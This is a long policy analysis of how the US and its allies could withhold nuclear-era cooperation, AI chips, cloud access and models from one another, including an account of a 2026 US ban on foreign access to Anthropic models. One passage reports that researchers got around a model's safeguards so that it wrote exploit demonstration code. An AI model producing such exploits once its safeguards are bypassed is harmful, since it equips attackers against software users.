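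Congress would probably have passed the McMahon Act even if it had seen the Quebec Agreement, though McMahon told Churchill the opposite in 1952. Truman had refused to hand over the plant designs before the act passed, and when members of Congress learned of the agreement in 1947, the British veto over the bomb outraged them.

*Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* describes how US officials planned in November 1947 to get rid of Britain's veto. They also wanted Britain to ship most of its 3,250 tons of uranium to Canada. Senator Arthur Vandenberg said that if they failed, he would propose conditions on Marshall Plan aid to Britain, which badly needed the money. In January 1948 the American, British and Canadian governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser arrangement. Britain lost its veto, and most of the new ore went to the United States. The two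 sides agreed to exchange information in nine areas, but Arneson admits that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted.

### What Britain, France and Canada did next

British ministers began to discuss building a bomb within weeks of Hiroshima. A scientific adviser later recalled being at a meeting in October 1946 where Bevin insisted on having one with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". A small group of ministers made the decision in January 1947, and Attlee's government hid a £100 million budget from Parliament. Britain tested its bomb off the coast of Western Australia on October 3, 1952, less than six years after the decision.

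About a month after Britain's 1952 atomic test, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, leaving Britain years behind again. The British test did not bring American cooperation. Congress had allowed some sharing in *Public Law 235* (1951) but kept the main restrictions on weapons. Churchill's Cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957.

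In mid-1958, Congress changed the law to let the president share weapon design information with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own weapons. An ally therefore had to build a bomb before the United States would help it improve the design. Britain qualified, and on July 3 the two governments signed the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement, which Prime Minister Harold Macmillan called "the Great Prize". The agreement took effect in August, 12 years after the McMahon Act, and covers nuclear materials and technology as well as information.

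France started with less. De Gaulle's government founded an atomic energy commission in October 1945, and scientists returning from the Montreal Laboratory helped build it. One of them, Lew Kowarski, had led construction of Canada's ZEEP reactor and then directed work on the first French reactor, which started in 1948. Another, the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, worked on extracting plutonium. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on February 13, 1960. The United States later made nuclear agreements with France too, but none was as broad as its agreement with Britain.

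Canada did not build an atomic bomb, and C. D. Howe, its representative on the Combined Policy Committee, told Parliament in December 1945 that it did not intend to. The country kept its Chalk River laboratory, which became an important center for reactor research and helped develop the CANDU, Canada's own line of power reactors. It relied on its alliance with the United States for protection.

### What absorption and exclusion each did

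Absorption into the Manhattan Project gave Britain trained people, including Penney, who led the design of the British bomb, a plutonium implosion device like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Americans had given the British mission good access to the design work but little to the factories, and its knowledge had gaps, for example in plutonium metallurgy. Britain ended the war without a single production plant, having spent two years without a bomb project of its own.

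Exclusion then took away Britain's alternative to building its own bomb. Britain would probably have acquired the bomb anyway, and sooner with American help, even though ministers decided to build it only five months after Truman signed the McMahon Act. British leaders had told the Americans in July 1943 that they wanted nuclear weapons after the war, and in 1946 they were asking for either finished bombs or the data to start their own production. Some ministers also feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe, or that Britain would stop being a great power.

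The cut-off had a clearer effect on Britain's independence. Between 1952 and 1958, Britain designed and built its own bombs with little American help. After cooperation resumed, it came to rely on American missiles, first Polaris and then Trident. By the standard used here, Britain was closest to being a power center while the United States excluded it from cooperation.

Canada faced the same American law and had some of the same expertise, but its government did not want a bomb. Excluding allies led to a new nuclear power only where the government was already inclined to build a bomb and was willing to pay for it.

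### How well the comparison fits AI

The legal lesson of the Manhattan Project applies best to AGI, because it doesn't depend on nuclear physics. A president could promise Britain a share in an AGI project, and a later Congress could end the sharing by statute. A Senate-approved treaty would be politically harder to abandon, but Congress can override a treaty in domestic law too. An ally would be safer holding something physical, such as its own data centers with a working copy of the model.

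Catching up looks much more expensive for allies now. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or $28 billion in 2025 money. Attlee's hidden £100 million was worth roughly $400 million at the 1947 exchange rate. That may not have been the full cost, but it suggests that a determined medium-sized country could build a bomb for a fraction of what the Americans spent. The $1 trillion training run that Forethought projects would cost about 35 times as much as the Manhattan Project. A follower could save money by copying known methods, but it would still need a lot of hardware.

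A bomb also stays useful after better ones are built, which may not be true of an AI model. Britain had only about ten bombs in 1955, but even a small arsenal of outdated weapons can destroy cities and deter an attack. A model five years behind the American frontier might give an ally little protection against a country with far better AI. If so, an excluded ally would have to keep up year after year, whereas Britain needed to succeed only once or twice.

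Uranium gave Britain something to bargain with. Under an interim deal in 1946, it received half of the newly available ore, more than it could use, while the American program ran short. Britain still got a poor bargain, because it needed American aid more than the Americans needed its ore. An ally's stockpile of AI chips would lose value while it negotiated, because chips become outdated within a few years, whereas ore can be stored for decades.

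Most of the British mission at Los Alamos worked for their own government and went home when the job was done, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers work for an American company, come from many countries and can change employers. An AGI program could offer them high pay and permanent residence, and might never send them back. But American labs rely heavily on researchers born abroad, so a ban on sharing information with foreigners as strict as the McMahon Act's would damage the American program too.

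The Quebec Agreement's limit on commercial use would also be much harder to accept today. Churchill could agree to it because Britain did not have a nuclear industry yet. Mistral and Cohere already have customers and investors, and a clause that let a US president decide what they could sell would threaten their business.

This evidence comes from one project, one war and one American law. Other joint ventures, such as Intelsat, began in peacetime and involved nothing as secret. Even in the nuclear case, the causes are hard to separate. The 1958 agreement is usually explained by Britain's hydrogen bomb, but the Soviet Union had launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, a month before the successful British test, and the launch frightened American officials into wanting more help from their allies. An ally that planned to regain access to an American program by building its own technology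 would be assuming that Britain's bomb mattered more than Sputnik.

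## What can Washington and its allies withhold from each other?

Washington could cripple an allied lab within days if the lab rents its chips from American companies or has an American owner. Allied governments control supplies that no American project could replace, above all Dutch chipmaking machines and most of the world's AI memory. But withholding them would mainly reduce the number of chips made in later years, and a US program could keep training with the chips it already had.

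### Orders to a US parent company

Alphabet appoints the directors of its London subsidiary, sets the subsidiary's budget and decides how many chips the researchers there get. An American order to Alphabet wouldn't need legal force in Britain, because Alphabet could carry it out by instructing its staff. Mistral, Cohere and Sakana AI have American investors but no American parent, so Washington can't direct them through a parent company.

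Host governments sometimes fight such orders. In June 1982 the Reagan administration banned foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors anyway. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from complying with the ban. Reagan dropped the sanctions that November.

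The Europeans had an advantage in that dispute because the compressors were on their soil and local managers could ship them. But if an AI lab's weights and chips are in American data centers, its parent company can lock out the foreign staff without anyone abroad having to cooperate.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act is the Cold War law behind the "DX rating" that the US-China commission wanted for AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I of the law lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them first. Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things the military needs.

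Priority ratings under Title I "have no legal authority outside of the United States", according to *Special Priorities Assistance* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. An American official therefore can't use one to make Mistral train a model or to make TSMC's plants in Taiwan put an American order first.

A rating can still hurt an allied lab indirectly. Suppose a US program places a rated order with Nvidia for 500,000 chips. Nvidia is an American company, so it has to fill that order before its commercial ones. The rating doesn't bind TSMC, which makes the chips in Taiwan, but Nvidia has already booked the factory time and can decide which customers get the finished chips. A French lab that ordered months earlier would have to wait.

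Washington has to ask foreign suppliers for priority delivery. The Pentagon has "security of supply" arrangements with 16 countries that let it make such requests to their companies, and a separate arrangement with Canada. The eCFR's list includes the UK, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but not France, Germany or Taiwan. Taiwan's TSMC, the most important chip manufacturer, is therefore outside even this informal system, except for its plants in Arizona, where American law applies.

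Under these arrangements, an allied government can also sponsor a company's request for a priority rating on American goods, and the Pentagon decides whether to endorse it. The scheme covers military programs and critical infrastructure, so it would not cover an ordinary commercial lab. But Washington could use the existing scheme to move an ally's chip order up the queue as a reward for joining the US program.

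Canada, the UK and Australia also have a special position in the act's definition of a "domestic source". The definition mostly governs who can receive money, though people sometimes take it to mean that American officials can give orders to companies in those countries. Title 50 of the U.S. Code generally defines a domestic source as a business that does substantially all of its contracted research and production in the United States or Canada, and buys substantially all of its components from similar businesses.

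In December 2023, Congress added Australia and the UK to the Defense Production Act's definition of a "domestic source", but only for Title III. Their companies qualify only when American and Canadian companies can't fully meet a need, and the need must concern defense articles or materials critical to national security. Companies in France, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea count as foreign sources. Cohere could therefore qualify for Title III money more easily than a British lab, and Mistral could not qualify as a domestic source if it did its work in France. None of these labs would have to obey a Title I order in its home country.

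The act's future has been uncertain. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, and a House committee had voted 41–0 in April for a bill to extend them by five years. The bill would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. That condition would be easy to meet for an AGI program, since presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely. Trump was still using the act after the scheduled expiry date, invoking it on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

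### Export controls that follow the technology

US export law applies well beyond US borders. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it covers everything in the United States, American goods wherever they are, some foreign goods with enough American content, and, under the foreign direct product rule, some foreign goods made directly with American technology or software.

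The rule applies US export law to foreign products that meet three conditions. The product must come directly from certain American technology or software, or from a plant whose main equipment does. It must be of a kind the rule covers, such as advanced chips. Its destination and intended user must also fall within the rule's scope. If all three conditions are met, the seller may need an American licence, even for a sale between two foreign companies.

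Nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition. Chip designers depend on software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and chip plants use American machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. When the Commerce Department applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments that September. TSMC gave up a customer that had provided about a seventh of its revenue because losing access to American tools would have been far worse.

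The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have applied this approach worldwide. It required licences for exporting advanced AI chips and some model weights to any country, and sorted countries into three groups. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* counts 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones and a middle group of everyone else. Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands were in the low-risk group, so their companies could have bought chips with few restrictions. Some other allies, including Poland, were in the middle group and would have faced limits.

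The rule controlled the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that a new foreign direct product rule extended this control to certain weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export such weights, but not to countries under an arms embargo.

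Under those terms, a French company that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed an exception to US export rules to send it to a customer in Brazil. It would probably have qualified, but Washington could have changed the exception. The Trump administration scrapped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, so nobody tested Washington's claim to control such exports. The earlier chip controls stayed in force, and any later administration could use the same legal theory.

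Washington had already used a similar exemption for chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 it extended US control over foreign-made tools going to China, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had agreed to restrict such exports themselves. South Korea got no exemption. Allies have good terms partly because they cooperate with US policy, so a dispute over AGI could put those terms at risk.

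### The current chip rules for allies

As of December 2026, the main countries with AI labs, other than the United States and China, can still buy advanced American chips without a general licence requirement. The Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Under the draft, even close allies would have had to invest more in American data centers before buying chips in large quantities, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026).

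A narrower rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that it restores licence requirements for several groups of countries the US considers risky, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The UK, France, Canada and Japan are not on the list.

The rule may still affect allied companies. It controls chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies with Chinese parents, so a European data center would have to vet its customers. It also exempts qualifying American companies from the new licence requirement in the five added countries. Microsoft might therefore be able to equip a data center in Malaysia without a licence when a French competitor there needed one.

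The rule also shows how quickly Washington can act. The Commerce Department announced it on November 15, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect four days later. The department didn't need a vote in Congress or the consent of any ally. Washington could use the same procedure to cut off Britain or France, though that would do far more economic damage and face much stronger opposition from Nvidia.

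### Rented chips and chips that allies own

New export rules don't switch off chips that are already running, so an allied lab is more exposed if it rents its chips than if it owns them. A lab that rents from Amazon, Microsoft or Google could lose access the same day. Industry estimates from 2025 gave those three companies about 70% of the European cloud market, and all European providers about 15%. Those figures cover ordinary business computing as well as AI, so they are only a rough guide to where allied labs train. But Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that most computing power, like the frontier models, is in the United States.

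Letting a foreigner use a chip over the internet has generally not counted as an export under American law, because Commerce Department advisory opinions going back to 2009 treated rented computing as a service. The House voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill was still in a Senate committee in March. Its definition of remote access, quoted by Latham & Watkins, applies to any "foreign person" if officials find a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That wording would cover a developer in Toronto or Paris, although the bill's sponsors were thinking of China.

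The US government may not need the new law to get cloud companies to drop foreign customers. It could threaten their federal contracts, use emergency sanctions powers, or simply ask. Companies that had joined the national program would also have their own reasons to drop those customers, because they would need their chips for the program.

An allied lab that owns its chips is in a much safer position. Washington could stop new deliveries, and might stop Nvidia from sending spare parts and software updates, but the installed chips would keep working. Some would fail each year, and the lab's cluster would slowly shrink compared with American ones.

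That safety might not extend to future chips. Belfield describes a design called remote enforcement, in which a chip would slow down or stop working unless an outside party regularly renewed its digital certificate. He suggests it for disabling smuggled chips, but a government that held the keys for signing certificates could also disable an ally's data center. An ally buying these chips would want to hold the keys itself.

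Chatham House advises Britain to build enough computing power on its own soil to run critical AI services, rather than try to outbuild the US or China. Any surplus would go to start-ups, universities and a technology stack shared with other middle powers. This capacity would keep hospitals and ministries running if American companies cut Britain off, but it wouldn't be enough to train frontier models.

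### The allied supply chain

The chip supply chain also gives allies something to withhold. Belfield points out that each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

ASML in the Netherlands is the extreme case, because it makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and no American company sells a substitute. ASML has recently shipped roughly 40 to 55 a year, at about $200 million or more each. The Dutch government already controls their export and, under American pressure, has kept them out of China since 2019.

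ASML can't build its EUV machines without the United States. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, and Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors. If the Dutch government stopped exports to American chip plants, Washington could block exports of the light source. Neither country could then get new EUV machines, and either would probably need many years to replace the parts it was missing.

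South Korea's leverage would work faster. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, right next to the processor. In 2025 the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung sold about four fifths of it, and Micron, an American company, sold the rest. If both Korean companies stopped deliveries, Nvidia could run out of stocks within months and would then have only what Micron could make. A cutoff would also badly hurt Korea, since memory is one of its largest exports and its plants rely on American equipment.

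Japan leads in some less well-known chipmaking products. By common industry estimates, its companies supply about 90% of advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and Tokyo Electron has a similar share of the machines that apply it. Japanese companies also make more than half of the world's silicon wafers. Chip plants use photoresist every day and can't store it for years, so a ban on photoresist exports would affect them much sooner than a ban on new machines.

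In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip materials to South Korea, including photoresist and hydrogen fluoride. Korean companies drew on stocks, found other suppliers and made more of the materials themselves, and their chip plants kept running. Japanese exporters lost sales, and the two governments ended the dispute in 2023. Japan never imposed a complete ban, which could do more damage, but the episode suggests that a country with a large share of the market for a material can't necessarily stop another country's factories by restricting exports.

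Allies would also struggle to aim these measures at the United States. Most of the chips for an American program would come from TSMC in Taiwan. If Japan or the Netherlands stopped supplying TSMC, Taiwan would suffer first, and every TSMC customer, including European and Japanese companies, would lose chips. To cut off only the American program, allies would have to tell TSMC which customers it could serve. The United States can do that through the foreign direct product rule, but the Dutch and Japanese have no comparable system for controlling what others make with their machines and materials. Taiwan itself could refuse to ship the chips, but it depends on American weapons and military support against China.

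### Investment screening, people and power

A country can block a foreign buyer from taking over one of its labs. The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government before taking a stake above 25% in a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Deals completed without the required approval are void. Ministers can also examine purchases of assets such as intellectual property. In November 2022 they used the act to make the Chinese-owned company Nexperia sell most of its stake in a Welsh chip plant. France, Canada and Japan also have investment screening laws.

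Governments could use these laws to stop Washington's program from buying Mistral or Cohere, or at least to delay a deal and attach conditions. The laws don't stop engineers from resigning and taking jobs in California. They are also less useful against a company that already has a foreign owner, since they mainly give governments a say when ownership or control changes. How British law applies to Google DeepMind is more complicated.

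A government can go further and take control of a foreign-owned company on its soil, but other countries may retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take powers over Nexperia's Dutch headquarters. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and within weeks European carmakers warned that they would run out of simple chips. The Dutch suspended the order in November. The United States could retaliate more broadly than China did, by withholding cloud services, payments, weapons and AI models as well as chips.

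Allied countries also educate many of the researchers that American labs hire, but they have few acceptable ways to withhold these researchers. A democracy can't easily ban its computer scientists from moving abroad. It could pay them more to stay or refuse to let people with security clearances join the American program.

Allies might also be able to bargain with electricity for data centers. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. A data center drawing that much power all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours. France's net electricity exports in 2024 were roughly twice that, though its surplus varies from hour to hour. Canada and Norway have large hydroelectric systems.

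If allies refused to host American data centers, they would probably delay the program only modestly, because it could build at home or in the Gulf. Hosting them might give allies more leverage, because a host government can inspect a building, cut its electricity or seize the chips inside, whoever owns them.

### How quickly each measure would hurt

The times in this table are rough estimates based on how long the equipment takes to make and how much of it chip plants and data centers normally keep in reserve.

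| Measure | First serious effect | Hurt first |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud companies stop renting chips | Days | Allied labs without their own chips, and their customers |
| US gives orders to a lab's American parent | Days to weeks | The lab's foreign staff |
| US program takes priority for new chips | 3–6 months | Allied labs and ordinary American buyers |
| US stops chip exports to an ally | Months for planned clusters; existing ones keep running | Allied data centers and Nvidia |
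| South Korea withholds memory | A few months | Korean memory makers, Nvidia and all its customers |
| Japan withholds materials | Weeks to months | Japanese suppliers and Asian chip plants |
| Netherlands stops servicing EUV machines | Weeks to months | TSMC, Samsung and ASML itself |
| Netherlands stops selling EUV machines | 1–3 years | ASML, then all buyers of advanced chips |

Withholding new EUV machines is the measure commentators mention most, but it would be the slowest on the list to take effect. A new machine needs months of installation and testing before it makes sellable chips. The chips then take several more months to make, and they still have to be packaged and installed in a data center. Meanwhile, existing EUV machines would keep making chips. Denying those machines spare parts and engineers would work much faster, and ASML can reportedly disable some of them remotely.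 But most of them are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Netherlands would seriously harm other potential members of an allied bloc.

A simple example illustrates why installed chips matter so much. Suppose each big American lab's computing power doubles every year. If allies cut off all new chips, a lab would have half its planned compute after one year and a quarter after two. Suppose also that a national program merged four labs of equal size. The merged project would start with four times the compute of any one lab, which equals two years of growth. After two years without new chips, it would still have as much compute as a single lab would have had with normal deliveries.

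These assumptions favor the program somewhat. The labs use many of their chips to serve customers, and the government might not want to shut those services down. Chips spread across different data centers are also harder to use for a single training run. But the calculation ignores improvements in training methods, which would continue without new hardware. It also assumes that allies could cut off all new chips, which they couldn't, because the United States has some advanced chip plants of its own with EUV machines already installed.

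The two-year cushion is another reason to think allies could slow a US-only project only if AGI is still several years away. A Canadian or French lab cut off from new chips would have no such cushion, because it would start with far less compute and have no lab of similar size to merge and pool compute with.

### Could allies act together?

The Netherlands could stop exports of EUV lithography machines by itself, and South Korea could cut off most of the world's supply of memory chips for AI. They would need partners mainly to share the losses from American retaliation. Britain, France and Canada would have to take on some of those losses, because they would be asking the Dutch and Koreans to bear most of the risk on their behalf.

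The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, lets the EU restrict trade, services and investment when another country uses economic pressure to change EU policy. Examining a complaint can take four months, and a large majority of member states must then agree before the EU responds. It is also unclear whether keeping European labs out of an American program would alone count as coercion. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada are outside the EU and would need separate agreements.

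Security is the hardest obstacle to an allied embargo. The Netherlands relies on NATO, Japan and South Korea have American troops on their territory, and all three worry about China. A successful embargo would slow the American program while Chinese labs, which have learned to work with fewer advanced chips, carried on. An allied government would take that risk only if it feared an American monopoly on AGI at least as much as a Chinese lead. In 1946, Canada and Britain failed to hold a common line against Washington over atomic energy, even though they wanted similar things.

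A bargain is more plausible than an embargo. Allies could promise to keep supplying machines, memory and materials in return for a guaranteed share of each new generation of chips, delivered to data centers they own. They would do best to ask for chips early and in large numbers, because Washington could cancel future deliveries but would find it much harder to take back chips already running in Ontario or near Paris.

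## What did the US restrictions of 2026 do to allies?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable AI models, with no exception for allies. The ban lasted 18 days. In September the White House also asked American labs to keep new models from British safety testers until US officials had examined them, a request it reportedly dropped in October. Both disputes were about access to finished models, a smaller matter than a place in a national AGI program, but they are the best evidence so far of how the US government treats allies when it decides that a model is dangerous.

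### US policy before the ban

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House order that Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary review of new models. Developers can give the US government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before they release it to "other trusted partners", which officials help to choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that might need access, but it doesn't mention allied governments or companies.

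*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts this with EU law, which also lets officials require access to models, but on published grounds. Allies can't see the American threshold, so they can't predict which models they will have to wait for.

On June 5 Trump followed up with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He told them to adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, plan high-security computing centers, and make sure that no company or adversary can switch off or secretly alter an AI system that US forces depend on. Allies learned a week later that they had no such protection against the US government.

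The memorandum's only line on allies requires the secretary of state to prepare a strategy for working with them against threats from foreign AI and for sharing some American intelligence on the subject. The memorandum does not mention giving allies American models or bringing their labs into US projects.

### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that were using it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

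On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company had to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave them access without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report in the News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

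This was an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells one company it needs a licence for specified exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Officials don't publish the letters and had never sent one this broad.

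The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking users outside the United States wouldn't have been enough, because the ban also covered foreigners inside the country, such as a Canadian in Chicago. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A British company could still use Anthropic's older, weaker models or switch to a competitor's.

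Americans might not lose access next time. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy so that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. A company with that information could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans at home. Such a ban would cost the US economy much less, so the government could keep it in place longer.

### Why Washington acted

The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*,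 2026).

Anthropic thought the danger was minor. When it repeated the tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tried could also write the demonstration code. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, by Bracy, describes an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument and warned that the ban took good tools away from people defending computer systems.

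Lutnick's letter gave a different reason. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that the White House had heard that an organisation had gained access to Mythos, and was worried about a Chinese connection. US officials had also complained that some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China, reportedly referring to a South Korean telecoms company.

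Britain, Canada and France lost access even though none of these complaints was about them, because the letter put allies in the same category as all other foreigners. The South Korean case is more worrying for them, because it suggests that American officials may see an ally's own companies as a route for models to reach China. A secret AGI program would give officials more to protect and a stronger reason to think this way.

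### Treating a conversation as an export

The ban on foreigners inside the United States relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. Showing restricted chip designs to a French engineer in San Francisco is therefore an export to France. Chipmakers, defense contractors and universities have worked with this rule for decades, but it applies only to technology that the government controls, and nobody had previously treated a chatbot as controlled technology.

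Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

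Mayer Brown sees several problems with this. The act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify any such item. Even the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule covered only a model's weights. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick used it to require licences for every foreigner.

The boldest step was to treat remote access as an export, even though a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or the source code. Lutnick's approach contradicted the Commerce Department's advisory opinions on remote use, which were still on its website. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly have been needed if the department already had power over remote access.

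Some points support the government's case. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. The June 2 order didn't bar the restrictions, because it ruled out licensing only under its own review scheme and left the department's older powers unchanged. Officials could also argue more narrowly that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Detailed instructions for making a restricted weapon component might qualify, although most answers would not.

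Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, challenged the ban in a Washington federal court on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had built its platform on Fable 5 and asked the judge to cancel the order. The complaint argues that the government went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled. The government can argue that the case is moot because Lutnick has withdrawn the letter, and Legion can reply that he could send another. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

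The law therefore remains unsettled. This favors the US government in a crisis, because an American lab that receives such a letter has to decide within hours whether to obey, while a court may take months to rule on whether the letter was binding. The same legal theory would cover Google's Gemini models, including any that its London researchers helped to build.

### Britain asks for an exemption

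Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the weekend after the ban trying to get British people and companies exempted. A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to a copy of the story in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access* (2026). The official said the United States was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere. A source told the Telegraph that Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials indicated they would probably lift the ban for all countries together, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

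US officials were less willing to accept the risk for allies than for their own citizens. The letter let Americans at home keep using the models but did not exempt Britain. There was some logic to this. If a model was unsafe to release because its safeguards didn't work, they wouldn't work any better in London, and someone in a third country could have used a British account to get around the ban. But the same reasoning would apply to American accounts.

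Britain did not get an exemption, even though it had helped to test Fable 5. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models for dangerous abilities, was one of the organisations that together spent thousands of hours probing the product's safeguards before its release.

Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said the ban had stopped British hospitals from piloting the technology. Few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days. The loss was probably more serious for cyber defenders. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also cut off defenders in partner countries, who were using Anthropic's models to protect their systems.

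### How Canada and Europe responded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters on June 14 that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be making a mistake if they failed to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

French President Emmanuel Macron tried to regain access to Anthropic's models while hosting the G7 summit in Evian. On June 17 he met other leaders and technology executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that they explored giving "trusted partners" abroad access to the most advanced models. RUSI says that the leaders' meeting with Trump and the labs was inconclusive and did not address the directive itself. RUSI describes the summit as an attempt by European leaders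 to join a conversation between the White House and one company.

Other European politicians called the ban a "kill switch" and demanded AI that Washington couldn't turn off. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who warned that a country relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Britain and other middle powers. The ban made this and other plans for allied models more popular. The desire for independence predated the ban, since the European Commission had already proposed measures on chips, cloud services and AI on June 3.

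Allies reportedly responded by asking for access and planning to rely less on American suppliers. There were no reports of threats to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips, which would have been out of proportion to losing two chatbots for a few weeks. Allied governments would have much more reason to consider such threats if Washington permanently cut them off from AGI.

### Trusted partners

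On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5, the safer version for the public, stayed under the original controls.

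| Who wanted to use Mythos 5? | Licence needed after June 12 letter? | After June 26 letter? | After June 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in the United States | No, but the model was off | No, but only approved institutions had it | No |
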